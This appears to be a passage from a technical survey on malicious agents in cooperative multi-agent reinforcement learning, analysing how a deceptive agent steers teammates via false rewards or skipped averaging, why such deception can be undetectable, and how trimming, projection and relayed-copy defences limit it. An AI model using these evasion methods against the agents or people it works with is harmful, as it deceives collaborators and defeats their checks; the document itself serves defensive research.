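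Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, studied the same shortcut in single-agent learning, for tasks that consist of separate episodes. They proved that an update without the extra weight on early states need not be the gradient of any function. They also constructed a task in which exact updates drive the agent towards the worst possible policy, with or without discounting. In that task, $\gamma=0$ and one parameter controls the choice in every state. In the second state, the better action brings a small immediate loss and a large later gain, which the agent ignores because $\gamma=0$. The paper shows that an update can look like a policy gradient and still fail to maximise the intended objective, although its proof does not directly cover tasks that continue without end, as in the 2021 attack.

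*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats such an update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted objective. This suits a malicious agent that cares more about its long-run reward than about the first few steps.

*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring for the attacker. It proves that, for continuing tasks, the gap between the two directions, suitably normalised, shrinks at least in proportion to $1-\gamma$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. It also proves that exact expected updates still reach the best possible return if a single agent's policy has separate parameters for every state and action. The second result does not apply to a team whose members choose independently. The two agents that start by working 30% of the time get stuck even though there is only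 one state, so the weighting of states can't be the cause.

### What the malicious agent cannot obtain

The malicious agent can pass on an objective only to the extent that the shared features can represent it. Suppose it wants agent 1 to work and agent 2 to idle, so its reward is $a^1-a^2$, but the reward model's features are a constant and the number of workers, $a^1+a^2$. As long as both agents work equally often, the number of workers does not help predict this reward, so the best fit is a constant and neither actor receives a useful signal. The same features can represent the honest team's objective, $(a^1+a^2)/3$, exactly. The attack would work if $a^1$ and $a^2$ were separate features.

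A reward model that depends only on the state also limits the malicious agent. Figura and colleagues point out that agents using such a model need not observe the joint action. An action can then affect $\Delta$ only through the next state, so the malicious agent can't reward an action that has no effect on that state. The cooperative agents face the same limit, and in the work-or-idle example, which has only one state, they would not learn to work.

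Even with perfect features, the malicious agent gains from the deception only if the other agents' actions affect its reward. Suppose agent 3 can also choose whether to work, and its reward is $a^3$. Agent 1's choice then doesn't affect $\Delta$, so the average of $\Delta\psi^1$ is zero. Random noise moves agent 1's policy a little, but not consistently towards working or idling. If agents 1 and 2 start out equally likely to work or idle, each continues to earn about 1 per round, although it could have learned to earn 2. Agent 3 learns to work, as it would have without the deception.

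The grid world of Figura and colleagues is close to this case. The other agents can't move the adversary towards its target, so they can help it only by keeping out of its way to prevent collisions. The adversary's reward gives them no incentive to approach their own targets or avoid colliding with one another. Their poor results in the simulations can therefore be explained without assuming that the adversary is hostile.

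To make the others actively harm themselves, the malicious agent must broadcast a reward that depends on their success. The strategic agent does this by broadcasting the negative of the cooperative agents' mean reward. In the original work-or-idle example, that negative is $-(a^1+a^2)$, which is also agent 3's real reward, so the greedy and strategic attacks coincide. The two attacks usually differ, and Theorem 2 doesn't cover the strategic one, because the cooperative agents then follow the broadcast objective while the malicious agent's own policy pursues its real reward. With two different objectives, the policies may not settle.

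## Why private rewards make the deception hard to detect

The 2021 attack has an obvious weak point because the malicious agent skips the averaging step that the algorithm requires. A better algorithm might force every agent to average, or detect when one doesn't. That would solve the problem only if the vulnerability is specific to this algorithm rather than common to every method of combining private objectives.

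Sundaram and Gharesifard answered this question for the simpler problem described earlier, in which the team looks for the number that minimises the average of the agents' private functions $f_i$. Their Theorem 4.4 applies to any distributed algorithm that always finds this number when every agent is honest and the functions are convex with bounded slopes. Under any such algorithm, a single adversary can make all the agents converge to any value it chooses without being detected.

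### Honest behaviour with a false objective

The proof is short. Suppose that agent $N$ wants the team to settle on $\bar x$. It picks a convex function $\bar f_N$ whose slope at $\bar x$ cancels the slopes of all the others:

$$\bar f_N'(\bar x)=-\sum_{i\neq N}f_i'(\bar x).$$

The slopes now add up to zero at $\bar x$, so $\bar x$ minimises the sum. From then on, agent $N$ follows the algorithm exactly, as if $\bar f_N$ were its real function. An honest team could have had these same functions, and the algorithm would have to return $\bar x$ for that team. It receives the same inputs here, so it also returns $\bar x$. Any test that flagged agent $N$ would therefore also flag an honest agent whose real function was $\bar f_N$.

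For example, let two honest agents have the functions $(x-2)^2$ and $(x-6)^2$, and let the adversary want the answer 10. The honest slopes at 10 are 16 and 8. The function $(x-22)^2$ has a slope of −24 there, and the mean of 2, 6 and 22 is indeed 10. (Far from these values, the functions would have to continue as straight lines to keep their slopes bounded.)

This adversary had to know the other agents' functions, which the paper's threat model allows, but with a steep enough function it would not need to. If no honest agent's slope exceeds $L$, the adversary can use $M|x-\bar x|$ with $M\ge(N-1)L$, and the sum is minimized at $\bar x$ whatever the honest functions are. A common limit on every agent's slope would prevent this, because one agent could not outweigh the opposing slopes of many others, but the theorem assumes no such limit.

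The theorem does not apply to algorithms that sometimes miss the optimum even when every agent is honest, as trimming does. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches*, say that resilience comes with a loss of optimality. The theorem can also be avoided by restricting the agents' objectives. The survey reports that finding the honest agents' exact optimum requires redundancy among their objectives. With one adversary in a team of five, this means that any three honest agents must have the same optimum as all four. On the simulated grid, a policy that is best for three agents need not take the fourth to its target, so redundancy fails in the kind of team that needs to pool private rewards.

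### From a single number to a policy

Sundaram and Gharesifard limited their paper to functions of one number. Adding parameters doesn't help the team, since the problem with one number is a special case of the problem with many, and *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) draws the same conclusion for a related impossibility result. Reinforcement learning needs a separate argument, however, because its agents observe noisy rewards instead of whole functions, and their actions change what the others experience.

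Xie, Mou and Sundaram (2021), in *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning*, supplied one for Q-learning. Each agent has a private cost, and a central controller chooses actions that everyone can see. Their Proposition 5 covers any algorithm that guarantees the optimal values and policy for an honest team. The adversary, with real cost $c_N$, takes part as if its cost were

$$\bar c_N=c_N-\sum_{i\neq N}c_i.$$

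The team's total cost is then $c_N$, so everyone learns the policy that suits the adversary. According to the proof, they also learn the adversary's values, but the average cost as written is $c_N/N$, so the learned values are too small by a factor of $N$. This error doesn't affect the policy, because dividing every cost by $N$ doesn't change which action has the lowest cost.

In the networked actor-critic algorithm, each agent chooses its own actions instead of following a central controller, so the malicious agent must also act as an honest agent with the false reward would. The algorithm doesn't guarantee the best policy, so Proposition 5 doesn't strictly apply to it. But the algorithm will still find the same policies as it would for an honest team in which one agent really had the false reward.

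### Steering the team while averaging correctly

For given policies, the honest limits $\lambda_\theta$ and $v_\theta$ depend on the agents' rewards only through the team average. A malicious agent that wants this average to equal some reward $u$ can train on

$$\tilde r^j=N u-\sum_{i\neq j}r^i$$

and then average exactly as the algorithm prescribes. The columns of the consensus matrix stay balanced. All agents still converge to the estimates that a stubborn agent with reward $u$ would have given them.

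If the malicious agent doesn't know the others' rewards, it can train on a large multiple $M u$ instead. The team average is then proportional to $u$ plus $1/M$ times the sum of the others' rewards, and a large enough $M$ makes their contribution negligible.

In the work-or-idle example, agents 1 and 2 each earn 2 for working, and agent 3 loses 1 for each of them that works. Agent 3 can make them idle in three ways:

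| What agent 3 does | Reward it trains on when both work | Team's estimate when both work | What it must know about the others' rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never averages | −2 | −2 | Nothing |
| Averages and reports the exact false reward | −10 | −2 | Both rewards |
| Averages and reports ten times its own reward | −20 | About −5.3 | Roughly how large they are |

Both false rewards are much larger than the real ones, so a known limit on rewards would restrict them. Suppose everyone knows that rewards lie between −10 and 10, and the team must choose between options A and B. If each of four cooperative agents earns 6 more from A, their combined preference for A is 24. The malicious agent can claim to earn at most 20 more from B, so an honest average still favours A. A stubborn agent, however, would make the team choose B even if it preferred B by only 0.01. The convergence theorem doesn't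 set such a limit, because it requires only that rewards have some bound, however large.

### What neighbours could check

Figura and colleagues don't discuss how neighbours might catch an agent that skips the consensus step, but the update rules imply a test. Suppose a neighbour knows which messages agent $j$ received in the previous round and what weights it should have used. The neighbour can then compute the average from which agent $j$ should have started, and compare it with what agent $j$ sends next. For an agent that follows the rules,

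$$\tilde\lambda_t^j-\sum_k c_{t-1}(j,k)\,\tilde\lambda_{t-1}^k=\alpha_{v,t}\left[r_{t+1}^j-\hat r(s_t,a_t;\lambda_t^j)\right]f(s_t,a_t).$$

Everything on the right-hand side is known except $r_{t+1}^j$, which is a single number. The difference must therefore be a multiple of the current feature vector, with a length that corresponds to a possible reward. The critic's parameters give a second equation of the same kind, and both equations must yield the same reward.

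A stubborn agent starts from its own previous parameters, so its difference contains an extra term,

$$\tilde\lambda_{t-1}^j-\sum_k c_{t-1}(j,k)\,\tilde\lambda_{t-1}^k.$$

The gap between agent $j$ and the average builds up over many past situations, so it will rarely point in the direction of the current feature vector. For example, if the reward model has a separate entry for each situation and situation A has just occurred, an honest agent's message can differ from the average only in the entry for A. If the stubborn agent's entry for situation B is 4 while the average is 3.8, no reward received in A can explain the difference.

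With only one parameter, the test of direction is useless, and only the size of the difference can reveal the agent. It does reveal the agent early in the attack. For example, if the step size is 0.01 and a stubborn agent sends 4 when the average is −1, an honest agent would have needed a reward of 499 to send the same message.

Later the difference becomes much less suspicious. Suppose five agents are fully connected, with a stubborn agent at 4 and four cooperative agents whose mean reward is −6. Once the estimates settle, their average is about 3.62, and the stubborn agent's message implies a reward of about 42. An agent that averaged correctly and wanted the team to estimate 4 would have to report $5\cdot4+4\cdot6=44$. The two values are close because in both cases the malicious agent must cancel the others' corrections in every round, and they become equal as the step size goes to zero.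 The stubborn agent doesn't need to calculate this false reward, since the gap between its estimate and the team's average has the same effect.

An agent that averages correctly but lies about its reward passes the test as long as the false reward is within the known limits. The test is still useful because it limits the malicious agent to choosing one bounded number per round instead of a whole list of parameters, so the agent no longer has the total control that a stubborn agent has.

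#### Practical obstacles

In a fully connected team with fixed weights, such as the one Figura and colleagues simulated, every agent has the messages and weights needed for the test. In a sparser network, an agent doesn't receive messages from all of its neighbour's neighbours, so another agent would have to relay them. Lee and Panagou mention in their Q-learning paper that earlier work used messages from two links away to detect and isolate malicious agents.

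A stubborn agent can exploit unreliable links by claiming that no messages arrived, since the honest rules then let it keep its own parameters for that round. Neighbours could accept this occasionally and become suspicious if it happened every round. Learning in batches also weakens the test, because an agent that processes $m$ observations before sending can move its parameters along any linear combination of $m$ feature vectors. Once those vectors span the parameter space, the agent can move its parameters in any direction, and neighbours can check only whether the implied rewards are plausible.

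### What privacy still hides

A neighbour that can run this test can also solve the equation for the private reward. In the earlier two-agent example, both agents estimate the team average at −1. With a step size of 0.01 and a single feature equal to 1, agent 1 then sends −0.95 and agent 2 sends −1.05. A neighbour can divide each change by 0.01 and add the result to −1 to get 4 and −6, the agents' exact private rewards.

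The algorithm therefore keeps rewards secret only from agents that lack some of the inputs, the weights or the step size. In a linear version of the fully connected simulation by Figura and colleagues, agents could work out each other's rewards, although Figura and colleagues describe these as remaining unknown to the rest of the network. This also helps the attacker, which can collect the others' rewards over earlier rounds and use them to calculate the exact false reward.

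However, this calculation recovers only the reward that agent $j$ used in its update. Neighbours cannot determine from the messages whether agent $j$ actually received that reward. They would need outside evidence, such as an agent's target cell on the grid or a company's accounts.

Detection is much easier when all agents measure the same thing, as in sensor networks. Pirani and colleagues describe an algorithm for estimating an unknown quantity from many sensors. Each agent compares its estimate with its neighbours' and raises a flag if the distance exceeds a threshold that changes over time. If the honest agents are connected and together have enough information to determine the quantity, either they all detect the adversaries or their estimates still converge to the true value.

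That logic assumes a common true value. Two honest sensors that measure the same temperature should roughly agree, but two honest team members can receive rewards of 4 and −6 for the same joint action. Such disagreement is normal, and it is the reason they average.

### Not knowing whose rewards to count

*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies how agents estimate the value of a fixed policy, without trying to improve it. The Byzantine agents follow that policy and can corrupt only their messages. Theorem 1 states that no algorithm can guarantee that the honest agents learn the policy's value based on the plain average of their own rewards. In September 2026, Lee and Panagou cited this result for the broader claim that learning optimal policies is generally impossible in the presence of Byzantine agents.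 Their Q-learning paper from April describes the result more exactly, as the impossibility of evaluating the honest agents' average reward.

The proof uses a team in which agent $i$ always receives the reward $i$. With five agents, the honest agents' average reward is 3.5 if agent 1 is Byzantine and 2.5 if agent 5 is. In both cases, the Byzantine agent follows the algorithm exactly, so agents 2, 3 and 4 receive the same messages and can't arrive at 3.5 in one case and 2.5 in the other.

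This example doesn't show anything about policies, because the rewards are the same whatever the agents do. Suppose instead that agent 2 chooses between A and B. Agent 1 earns 3 more from B, agent 5 earns 3 more from A, and the others earn the same from both. If agent 1 is Byzantine, the honest agents are better off with A. If agent 5 is Byzantine, they are better off with B. Agent 2 can't tell these cases apart, so no algorithm can always lead it to the right choice. Lee and Panagou's broader statement is therefore correct, even though the paper they cite doesn't prove it. Their own defence avoids this problem because it assumes that all agents are honest, so every agent's reward counts.

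Hairi and colleagues also asked whether the honest agents could at least learn some weighted average of their rewards. With up to $H$ Byzantine agents, no algorithm can guarantee a positive weight to more than $|\mathcal N^+|-H$ of the $|\mathcal N^+|$ honest ones. In a team of five with one Byzantine agent, for example, an algorithm can guarantee a positive weight to at most three of the four honest agents. Su and Vaidya (2015) had found the same limit for optimisation in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*.

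Suppose agents 1 to 5 have rewards of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 5. If agent 5 is Byzantine, any weighted average of the honest rewards lies between 1 and 2. If agent 1 is Byzantine, the average lies between 2 and 5. Because rewards are private, the agents in the middle can't tell which case they are in, and only 2 is acceptable in both. If agent 1 is honest, an answer of 2 gives its reward no weight.

Agent 1 has an unusual reward here but has done nothing wrong. The same could happen to agent 3 in the work-or-idle example if its real loss were 5 per worker. Work would then do more harm than good, and the team should stop. But agent 3 would send the same messages as a liar whose real loss is 1. A rule that discounts extreme rewards protects the team from the liar, but it also discounts the reward of an honest agent that has the most to lose.

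Revealing every agent's rewards would distinguish these two agents, but it would not expose the greedy agent in the 2021 attack, which trains on its true reward. That agent misbehaves by taking far more than an equal share of influence, and its neighbours can detect this only by checking how it averages parameters.

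## How filtering received values limits the malicious agent

Agents that can't tell which neighbour is malicious can still limit the harm by ignoring values that stand out from the rest. The standard filter is trimming. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) developed a form that relies only on local information in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*. The agents must choose $H$, the most adversaries they want to withstand. When the shared value is a single number, each agent does the following in every round.

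1. It sorts the values it has received.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the $H$ largest, or all of them if there are fewer than $H$. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
3. It averages its own value with the values that are left.

Suppose an agent holds 5, receives 3, 4, 6, 9 and 100, and uses $H=1$. It discards 3 and 100 and moves to the average of 4, 5, 6 and 9, which is 6.

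If the malicious agent sends 8 instead of 100, its value survives and the receiving agent discards 9. But 8 lies between the honest values 6 and 9, so averaging it in has the same effect as averaging in one third of 6 plus two thirds of 9. Such a replacement is always possible with at most $H$ adversaries, because a malicious value survives only if it was never extreme or if the receiving agent discarded a more extreme honest value. In their November 2021 follow-up, Figura and colleagues therefore rewrite every trimmed average as a weighted average of the cooperative agents' values alone, so the consensus matrix no longer has a column for the stubborn agent, which determined the whole outcome under plain averaging.

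### How many links trimming needs

Trimming also discards honest values, which can split a team. Pirani and colleagues give an example with two equal groups, in which each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. If one group holds 0 and the other holds 1, each agent receives exactly one value that differs from its own, and with $H=1$ it discards that value. The groups never agree, even though no agent is malicious and the network is hard to disconnect. In a team of ten, disconnecting it would require removing five agents.

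The relevant property is robustness. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two disjoint non-empty groups of agents, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside its group. The network with two groups is only 1-robust.

Trimming needs a $(2H+1)$-robust network. In such a network, if the cooperative agents that currently hold the highest value form one group and those that hold the lowest form another, some member of one group has at least $2H+1$ neighbours outside its group. If that agent is in the highest group, at least $H+1$ of these neighbours are cooperative and hold lower values, because at most $H$ are malicious. The agent discards only $H$ low values, so at least one remains to bring its own value down. With $2H$ outside neighbours, only $H$ might be cooperative, and the agent could discard all their values. Pirani and colleagues report that $(2H+1)$-robustness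 is sufficient, and that for every $H$ some $2H$-robust network fails.

Even a complete graph, in which every agent is linked to every other, is only $\lceil n/2\rceil$-robust for $n$ agents, according to a lemma of LeBlanc and colleagues that Lee and Panagou cite in their Q-learning paper. This is because, if the agents are divided into two halves, each agent's only neighbours outside its own half are those in the other half. The guarantee therefore needs at least $4H+1$ agents, or five for one adversary and nine for two. The five fully connected agents in the 2021 simulation just meet the condition.

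A large team can meet this condition with far fewer links than it would take to connect every pair of agents. In their actor-critic paper, Lee and Panagou prove that $2H+1$ hubs are enough if each hub is linked to every other agent and the team has at least $4H+1$ members. With three hubs, a team of ten needs 24 links instead of 45.

### What influence is left

Trimming doesn't fully remove the malicious agent's influence. Suppose five fully connected agents estimate one constant reward with small, shrinking steps. The four cooperative agents receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.5. To simplify the arithmetic, each agent discards the largest and smallest of the five values, even if one is its own.

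If the malicious agent keeps sending 100, plain averaging brings every agent's estimate to 100. With trimming, the agents discard 100, but they also discard the lowest cooperative value, which always comes from the agent with a reward of 1. The estimate therefore settles at 3, the mean reward of the other three agents. If the malicious agent sends −100, the estimate settles at 2 by the same reasoning. It can also steer the estimate to any value between 2 and 3 by sending that value constantly. Sending 2.7, for example, pushes the estimate up when it is lower and down when it is higher. Trimming thus limits the malicious agent to choosing a value between 2 and 3, whereas plain averaging lets it choose any number.

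This can be enough to defeat the attack. Take a larger version of the work-or-idle example, with four cooperative agents that each earn 2 for working and a stubborn agent that loses 1 for each worker. If the reward model has a separate entry for every joint action, the estimates converge to these values:

| Number of agents working | Mean reward of the cooperative agents | Estimate without trimming | Estimate with trimming |
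|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −3 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

The team learns to idle without trimming, but with it, agents that start out equally likely to work or idle learn to work. However, when only one agent works, its reward of 2 is the highest value, so the others discard it and the estimate gives that agent no credit for working. Trimming therefore works better when several agents share a benefit than when only one receives it.

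### Why trimming each parameter separately can fail

The reward model and critic usually have many parameters, and extending the trimming to each one separately can go wrong, as Figura and colleagues show in their Example 1. The example has two equally likely states, $s=0$ and $s=1$, and three cooperative agents with rewards $r^i=i-4s$. The reward model is a straight line with an intercept and a slope, so $(2,-4)$ matches the team-average reward exactly. A malicious agent keeps sending $(5,-10)$ to everyone, and each agent discards the largest and smallest value of each parameter.

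In the paper's simulation, the estimate at $s=0$ rises above 3, the highest reward that any cooperative agent receives there. The limit can be worked out by hand. The agents discard the malicious intercept of 5, which is always the largest, along with agent 1's, so the team's intercept follows agents 2 and 3. They also discard the malicious slope of −10, which is always the smallest, along with agent 3's, so the team's slope follows agents 1 and 2.

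Write $x$ for the team's intercept and $y$ for its slope. The slope changes only in state 1, where agents 1 and 2 receive −2.5 on average, so it settles when $x+y=-2.5$. The intercept changes in both states. In state 0, agents 2 and 3 pull it towards 2.5. In state 1 they receive −1.5 on average, which is 1 more than the estimate, so they push it up. These effects balance when

$$(2.5-x)+1=0,$$

which gives $x=3.5$ and $y=-6$. The malicious agent's numbers never enter an average. They do their damage by determining which honest numbers the agents throw away.

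Both features equal 1 in state 1, so any honest agent's correction there, or any weighted average of such corrections, moves the intercept and the slope by the same amount. The trimmed update moves them by different amounts because it takes the intercept from one pair of agents and the slope from another. No honest agent, or average of honest agents, would have produced the resulting function.

Example 1 has four agents, one fewer than the robustness condition requires, but adding agents doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a fourth cooperative agent has reward $4-4s$, state 1 occurs three quarters of the time, and the malicious agent sends $(10,-20)$. The same calculation then gives an estimate of 6 in state 0, where the cooperative agents receive rewards between 1 and 4.

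Pirani and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. Trimming each parameter separately keeps it within the range of the honest values, so the parameter vector stays inside a box. The honest vectors and their weighted averages fill only part of that box. For example, if one honest agent estimates the reward as $4s$ and another as the constant 4, both predict 4 at $s=1$, but the box also contains $4+4s$, which predicts 8.

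An agent could use only a point that is certain to be a weighted average of honest vectors, whichever $H$ of its vectors are malicious. But Pirani and colleagues report that such a point is guaranteed to exist only if the agent has at least $(H+1)(d+1)$ vectors, where $d$ is the number of parameters in each. With one adversary and 100 parameters, the agent would need 202 vectors.

### Trimming errors instead of parameters

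Figura and colleagues avoid this requirement with a projection method. It uses the fact that an honest local step moves the parameters only along the current feature vector, by an amount that depends on a single number, the agent's error. For the reward model, agent $i$ estimates the error of neighbour $k$ as

$$\epsilon^{ik}=\frac{f_t^\top\left(\tilde\lambda_t^k-\lambda_t^i\right)}{\alpha_{v,t}\,\|f_t\|^2}.$$

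The numerator is the difference between two predictions for the current state and action, the neighbour's after its local step and agent $i$'s before its own. If the two agents held the same parameters before the step, the formula recovers the neighbour's error exactly. Agent $i$ trims these numbers, averages the rest into a single error $\epsilon^i$, and moves its own parameters along the shared features:

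$$\lambda_{t+1}^i=\lambda_t^i+\alpha_{v,t}\,\epsilon^i f_t.$$

The critic works the same way, with $\varphi_t$ in place of $f_t$. A malicious agent can still send any vector, but its neighbours reduce that vector to one number and trim it. If the step size is 0.01 and a stubborn agent predicts 4 while the others predict −1, its apparent error is 500 and the other agents discard that value.

In Example 1, the malicious line predicts 5 in state 0, which is too high, and −5 in state 1, which is too low. The agents therefore follow agents 2 and 3 in state 0 and agents 1 and 2 in state 1, but they now correct the intercept and slope together. With the same simplified rule for discarding values, the estimates are:

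| State | Cooperative agents' rewards | Their average | Estimate with separate trimming | Estimate with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=0$ | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| $s=1$ | −3, −2, −1 | −2 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The malicious agent still shifts both estimates by half a unit, but neither leaves the range of the honest rewards.

Even without trimming, projection also reduces the malicious agent's influence over situations that rarely occur. In a table with one entry per situation, plain averaging mixes every entry in every round, which gives the malicious agent much of that influence. Projection mixes only the entry for the current situation. In the earlier team of 101 agents with a step size of 0.05, the malicious agent's share of an entry used once in a hundred rounds would be 17% instead of 95%. But this protection disappears as the step size shrinks, and Figura and colleagues don't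 claim that projection alone provides resilience.

The defence weakens privacy because it requires every agent to do most of the calculation needed to work out private rewards. In some networks, a careful observer could already work them out.

Neural networks pose a further problem because the agents no longer share fixed features. Figura and colleagues' version for neural networks applies the projection only to the output layer and trims the hidden layers parameter by parameter, so the weakness in Example 1 could return in the hidden layers. The paper proves no convergence result for this version.

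### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Theorems 4 to 6 of Figura and colleagues apply to linear models in a $(2H+1)$-robust network with at most $H$ Byzantine agents. When policies are fixed, the cooperative agents' critics and reward models converge with probability one to a bounded neighbourhood of $v_\theta^+$ and $\lambda_\theta^+$ (Theorems 4 and 5). These are the limits an honest team would reach if it averaged only the cooperative agents' rewards. The estimates end up in this neighbourhood but may keep moving within it.

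According to Theorem 6, the cooperative agents' policies converge to a neighbourhood of a stable equilibrium for the same average reward. This requires the Byzantine agents' policies to settle, and to change more slowly than the critics learn, because otherwise the cooperative agents are adapting to an environment that keeps changing.

The 2021 attacker may not meet this condition once the defence works. In an undefended team, every agent ends up pursuing the attacker's reward, which helps the policies settle. With trimming, the cooperative agents and the attacker pursue conflicting objectives, and they can keep adjusting to each other indefinitely without settling.

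#### The size of the neighbourhood

For the reward model, the bound is

$$\left\|F^\top D_\theta^{s,a}F\left(\langle\lambda\rangle-\lambda_\theta^+\right)\right\|\le\|\Delta_\lambda\|,$$

where $\langle\lambda\rangle$ is the mean of the cooperative agents' parameters. Two effects determine $\Delta_\lambda$. The first is unequal weighting. Each agent trims for itself, so agent 1 may keep agent 2's value while agent 2 discards agent 1's. The columns of the matrix for the cooperative agents then no longer sum to one, and some rewards count for more than others. In the example with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the four agents' weights are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 when the malicious agent sends 100, which moves the estimate from 2.5 to 3. The second effect is that unequal weights also act on the small disagreements between agents that each local step creates.

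Both effects grow with the differences between the cooperative agents' rewards. If the rewards were 10, 20, 30 and 40, the same weights would shift the estimate by 5 instead of 0.5. If all four agents received 2.5, every weighted average would be 2.5 and the neighbourhood would shrink to a point. Figura and colleagues conclude that in this case Byzantine agents can't harm the estimates through their messages. But the guarantee is exact only when the cooperative agents' rewards are equal, and each of them then already observes the team average, so it could ignore every message and learn alone.

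#### From estimates to policies

A small error in the estimates can still reverse a policy. Suppose one agent chooses between A, which gives the four cooperative agents rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and B, which gives each of them 2.9. B has the higher average reward, 2.9 against 2.5. The malicious agent can't change the estimate for B, but it can raise the estimate for A to 3. The agent then learns to choose A, so its policy ends up at the opposite extreme from the right one. This doesn't contradict Theorem 6, which doesn't specify the size of the policies' neighbourhood. Lee and Panagou also point out that the size of such neighbourhoods is generally hard to determine.

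The proof in the 2021 version also has a gap. Lemma 8 states that the weights among cooperative agents always satisfy the spectral condition from the honest proof, but this can fail when the columns are unbalanced, as in the earlier ten-agent network with $H=0$. Measuring every agent's distance from the stubborn agent repaired the proof for the attack. That argument doesn't directly apply here because the agents average only along the current feature vector, which changes from round to round.

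### Choosing a whole vector

Bhowmick and colleagues avoid mixing parameters from different agents by having each agent adopt the medoid, the received vector with the smallest total distance to all the others. In Example 1, the agent would always adopt agent 2's parameters, which happen to match the team average. If the rewards at $s=0$ were 0, 2 and 7 instead, it would settle on 2, although the average is 3.

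The soft-medoid is a compromise between the medoid and the average. It weights each vector in proportion to $e^{-S/T}$, where $S$ is the vector's total distance to the others and $T$ is an adjustable temperature. A very low temperature gives the medoid, and a very high one gives the plain average.

Bhowmick and colleagues prove that both results stay bounded, however extreme the malicious vectors are, as long as malicious agents make up less than half of the neighbourhood. A bounded result can still be wrong, and their convergence theorems assume no adversary. Their agents also act in separate environments.

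### Checking relayed copies

All these filters evaluate a message by its content, whereas Lee and Panagou's 2026 methods check whether it arrived unaltered. Their actor-critic version keeps the honest algorithm's local updates and adds a second round of communication.

1. Each agent sends its updated parameters to its neighbours, labelled with its own index.
2. Each agent forwards everything it has received to all its neighbours.
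3. For every other agent $k$, the receiver collects the copies that claim to come from $k$, at most one from each neighbour.
4. It accepts the most common version if at least $\tau$ copies agree, and otherwise ignores $k$ for that round.
5. It averages the accepted parameters with its own.

The attacker can alter or drop at most $F$ transmissions per time step, counted over both rounds. Each pair of agents has a count equal to the number of neighbours they share, plus one if they are directly linked. The method requires $r>2F$ and every pair's count to be either at least $r$ or at most $r-2F-1$. The pairs with counts of at least $r$ must also connect the whole team. The threshold is $\tau=r-F$.

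If a pair's count is at least $r$, at least $r-F$ true copies remain after $F$ alterations, so the two agents accept each other. At most $F$ forged copies can agree, and $F$ is below the threshold. A pair with a low count can't reach the threshold even if the attacker adds $F$ copies, so the two agents ignore each other. For example, with $F=1$ and $r=3$, an agent that receives 4, 4 and 100 as copies of the same message accepts 4.

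Acceptance is always mutual, so equal weights for accepted agents give a matrix with balanced columns. No altered value enters an average. Under these conditions, the estimates converge with probability one to the same limits as without an attack, and the policies keep the honest algorithm's guarantee. The earlier Q-learning version needs more redundancy, partly because its attacker can corrupt both directions of $F$ links in each round. For $F=1$, it requires four matching copies and a count of at least seven.

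Relaying adds a lot of communication. An agent with nine neighbours sends its own message to each of them, then forwards up to nine messages to each, which adds up to 81 more. In Q-learning each message contains a single value, but in the actor-critic version it contains all the parameters of a critic and a reward model.

#### The assumption that every agent is honest

Exact recovery is possible here only because the attacker can corrupt links but not agents. Assumption 2 in the actor-critic paper states that every agent is cooperative and follows the protocol.

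The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the malicious agent of 2021. That agent sends the same parameters to everyone and its neighbours relay them faithfully, so all the copies agree. Matching copies show that a message arrived as sent, but not that the sender averaged before sending it.

Relaying can speed up the attack. Suppose a team of ten has three hubs, and the malicious agent is not one of them. Under the original algorithm with Metropolis weights, only the hubs receive its value directly, and averaging alone takes about 146 rounds to reduce the other agents' distance from that value to 1% of the initial distance. With relaying, all nine other agents receive the value and give it a weight of 1/10, and the same reduction takes about 44 rounds.

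Trimming limits a dishonest participant's influence but leaves an error, which relaying removes only if every participant is honest.

### The cost of checking the network

Both guarantees depend on how the network is connected. Deciding whether an arbitrary network is $(2H+1)$-robust is coNP-complete, so no known method stays efficient for large networks. Checking the definition directly requires comparing every pair of disjoint groups of agents. Ten agents form 28,501 such pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly, but 50 agents form about $3.6\times10^{23}$.

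Checking Lee and Panagou's condition takes a number of operations that grows only as $n^3$, which is 125,000 for 50 agents. If the matrix $A$ has a 1 for every pair of linked agents and a 0 elsewhere, then $A^2+A$ contains the counts for all pairs, and a standard search shows whether the pairs with a count of at least $r$ connect the team.

This advantage matters more for moving robots, whose links depend on which robots are in range, than for a network designed in advance, where the arrangement with hubs satisfies both conditions by construction.

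## What simulations show with and without filtering

The convergence theorems apply to linear models after infinitely many rounds. Experiments are needed to test whether the attack also works on neural networks within a realistic training run, and whether filtering then protects the team.

### The 2021 grid world

Figura and colleagues first tested the attack on five agents on a 6×6 grid. At each step an agent could move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. It lost one point for each horizontal or vertical move separating it from its own target, and another for each agent it collided with. All five agents could communicate, and in the honest team they gave each other weights of 1/5. In the attacked team, agent 1 was a greedy agent, which kept its real reward but skipped the averaging.

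The actors, critics and reward models were neural networks with two hidden layers. Training lasted 200 episodes, each starting from random positions and ending after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the agents reached their targets. The agents therefore took at most 200,000 joint steps in an environment with about 60.5 million joint states, so they visited no more than 0.33% of the states and had to generalise to the rest.

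Without the attack, all five agents learned near-optimal policies and reached their targets. Under attack, only agent 1 did. The reward models converged in both cases, but more slowly in the attacked team.

Figura and colleagues plot the returns as curves and give no table, but the reward rule shows how large the gap between success and failure can be. The longest possible distance is 10 cells, so an agent that heads straight for its target loses at most 55 points on the way. An agent that wanders aimlessly is on average about 3.9 cells from a randomly placed target, so it loses about 3,900 points over 1,000 steps, not counting collisions. A gap that large would be obvious even in a single training run, which matters because the paper doesn't state how many runs its curves cover.

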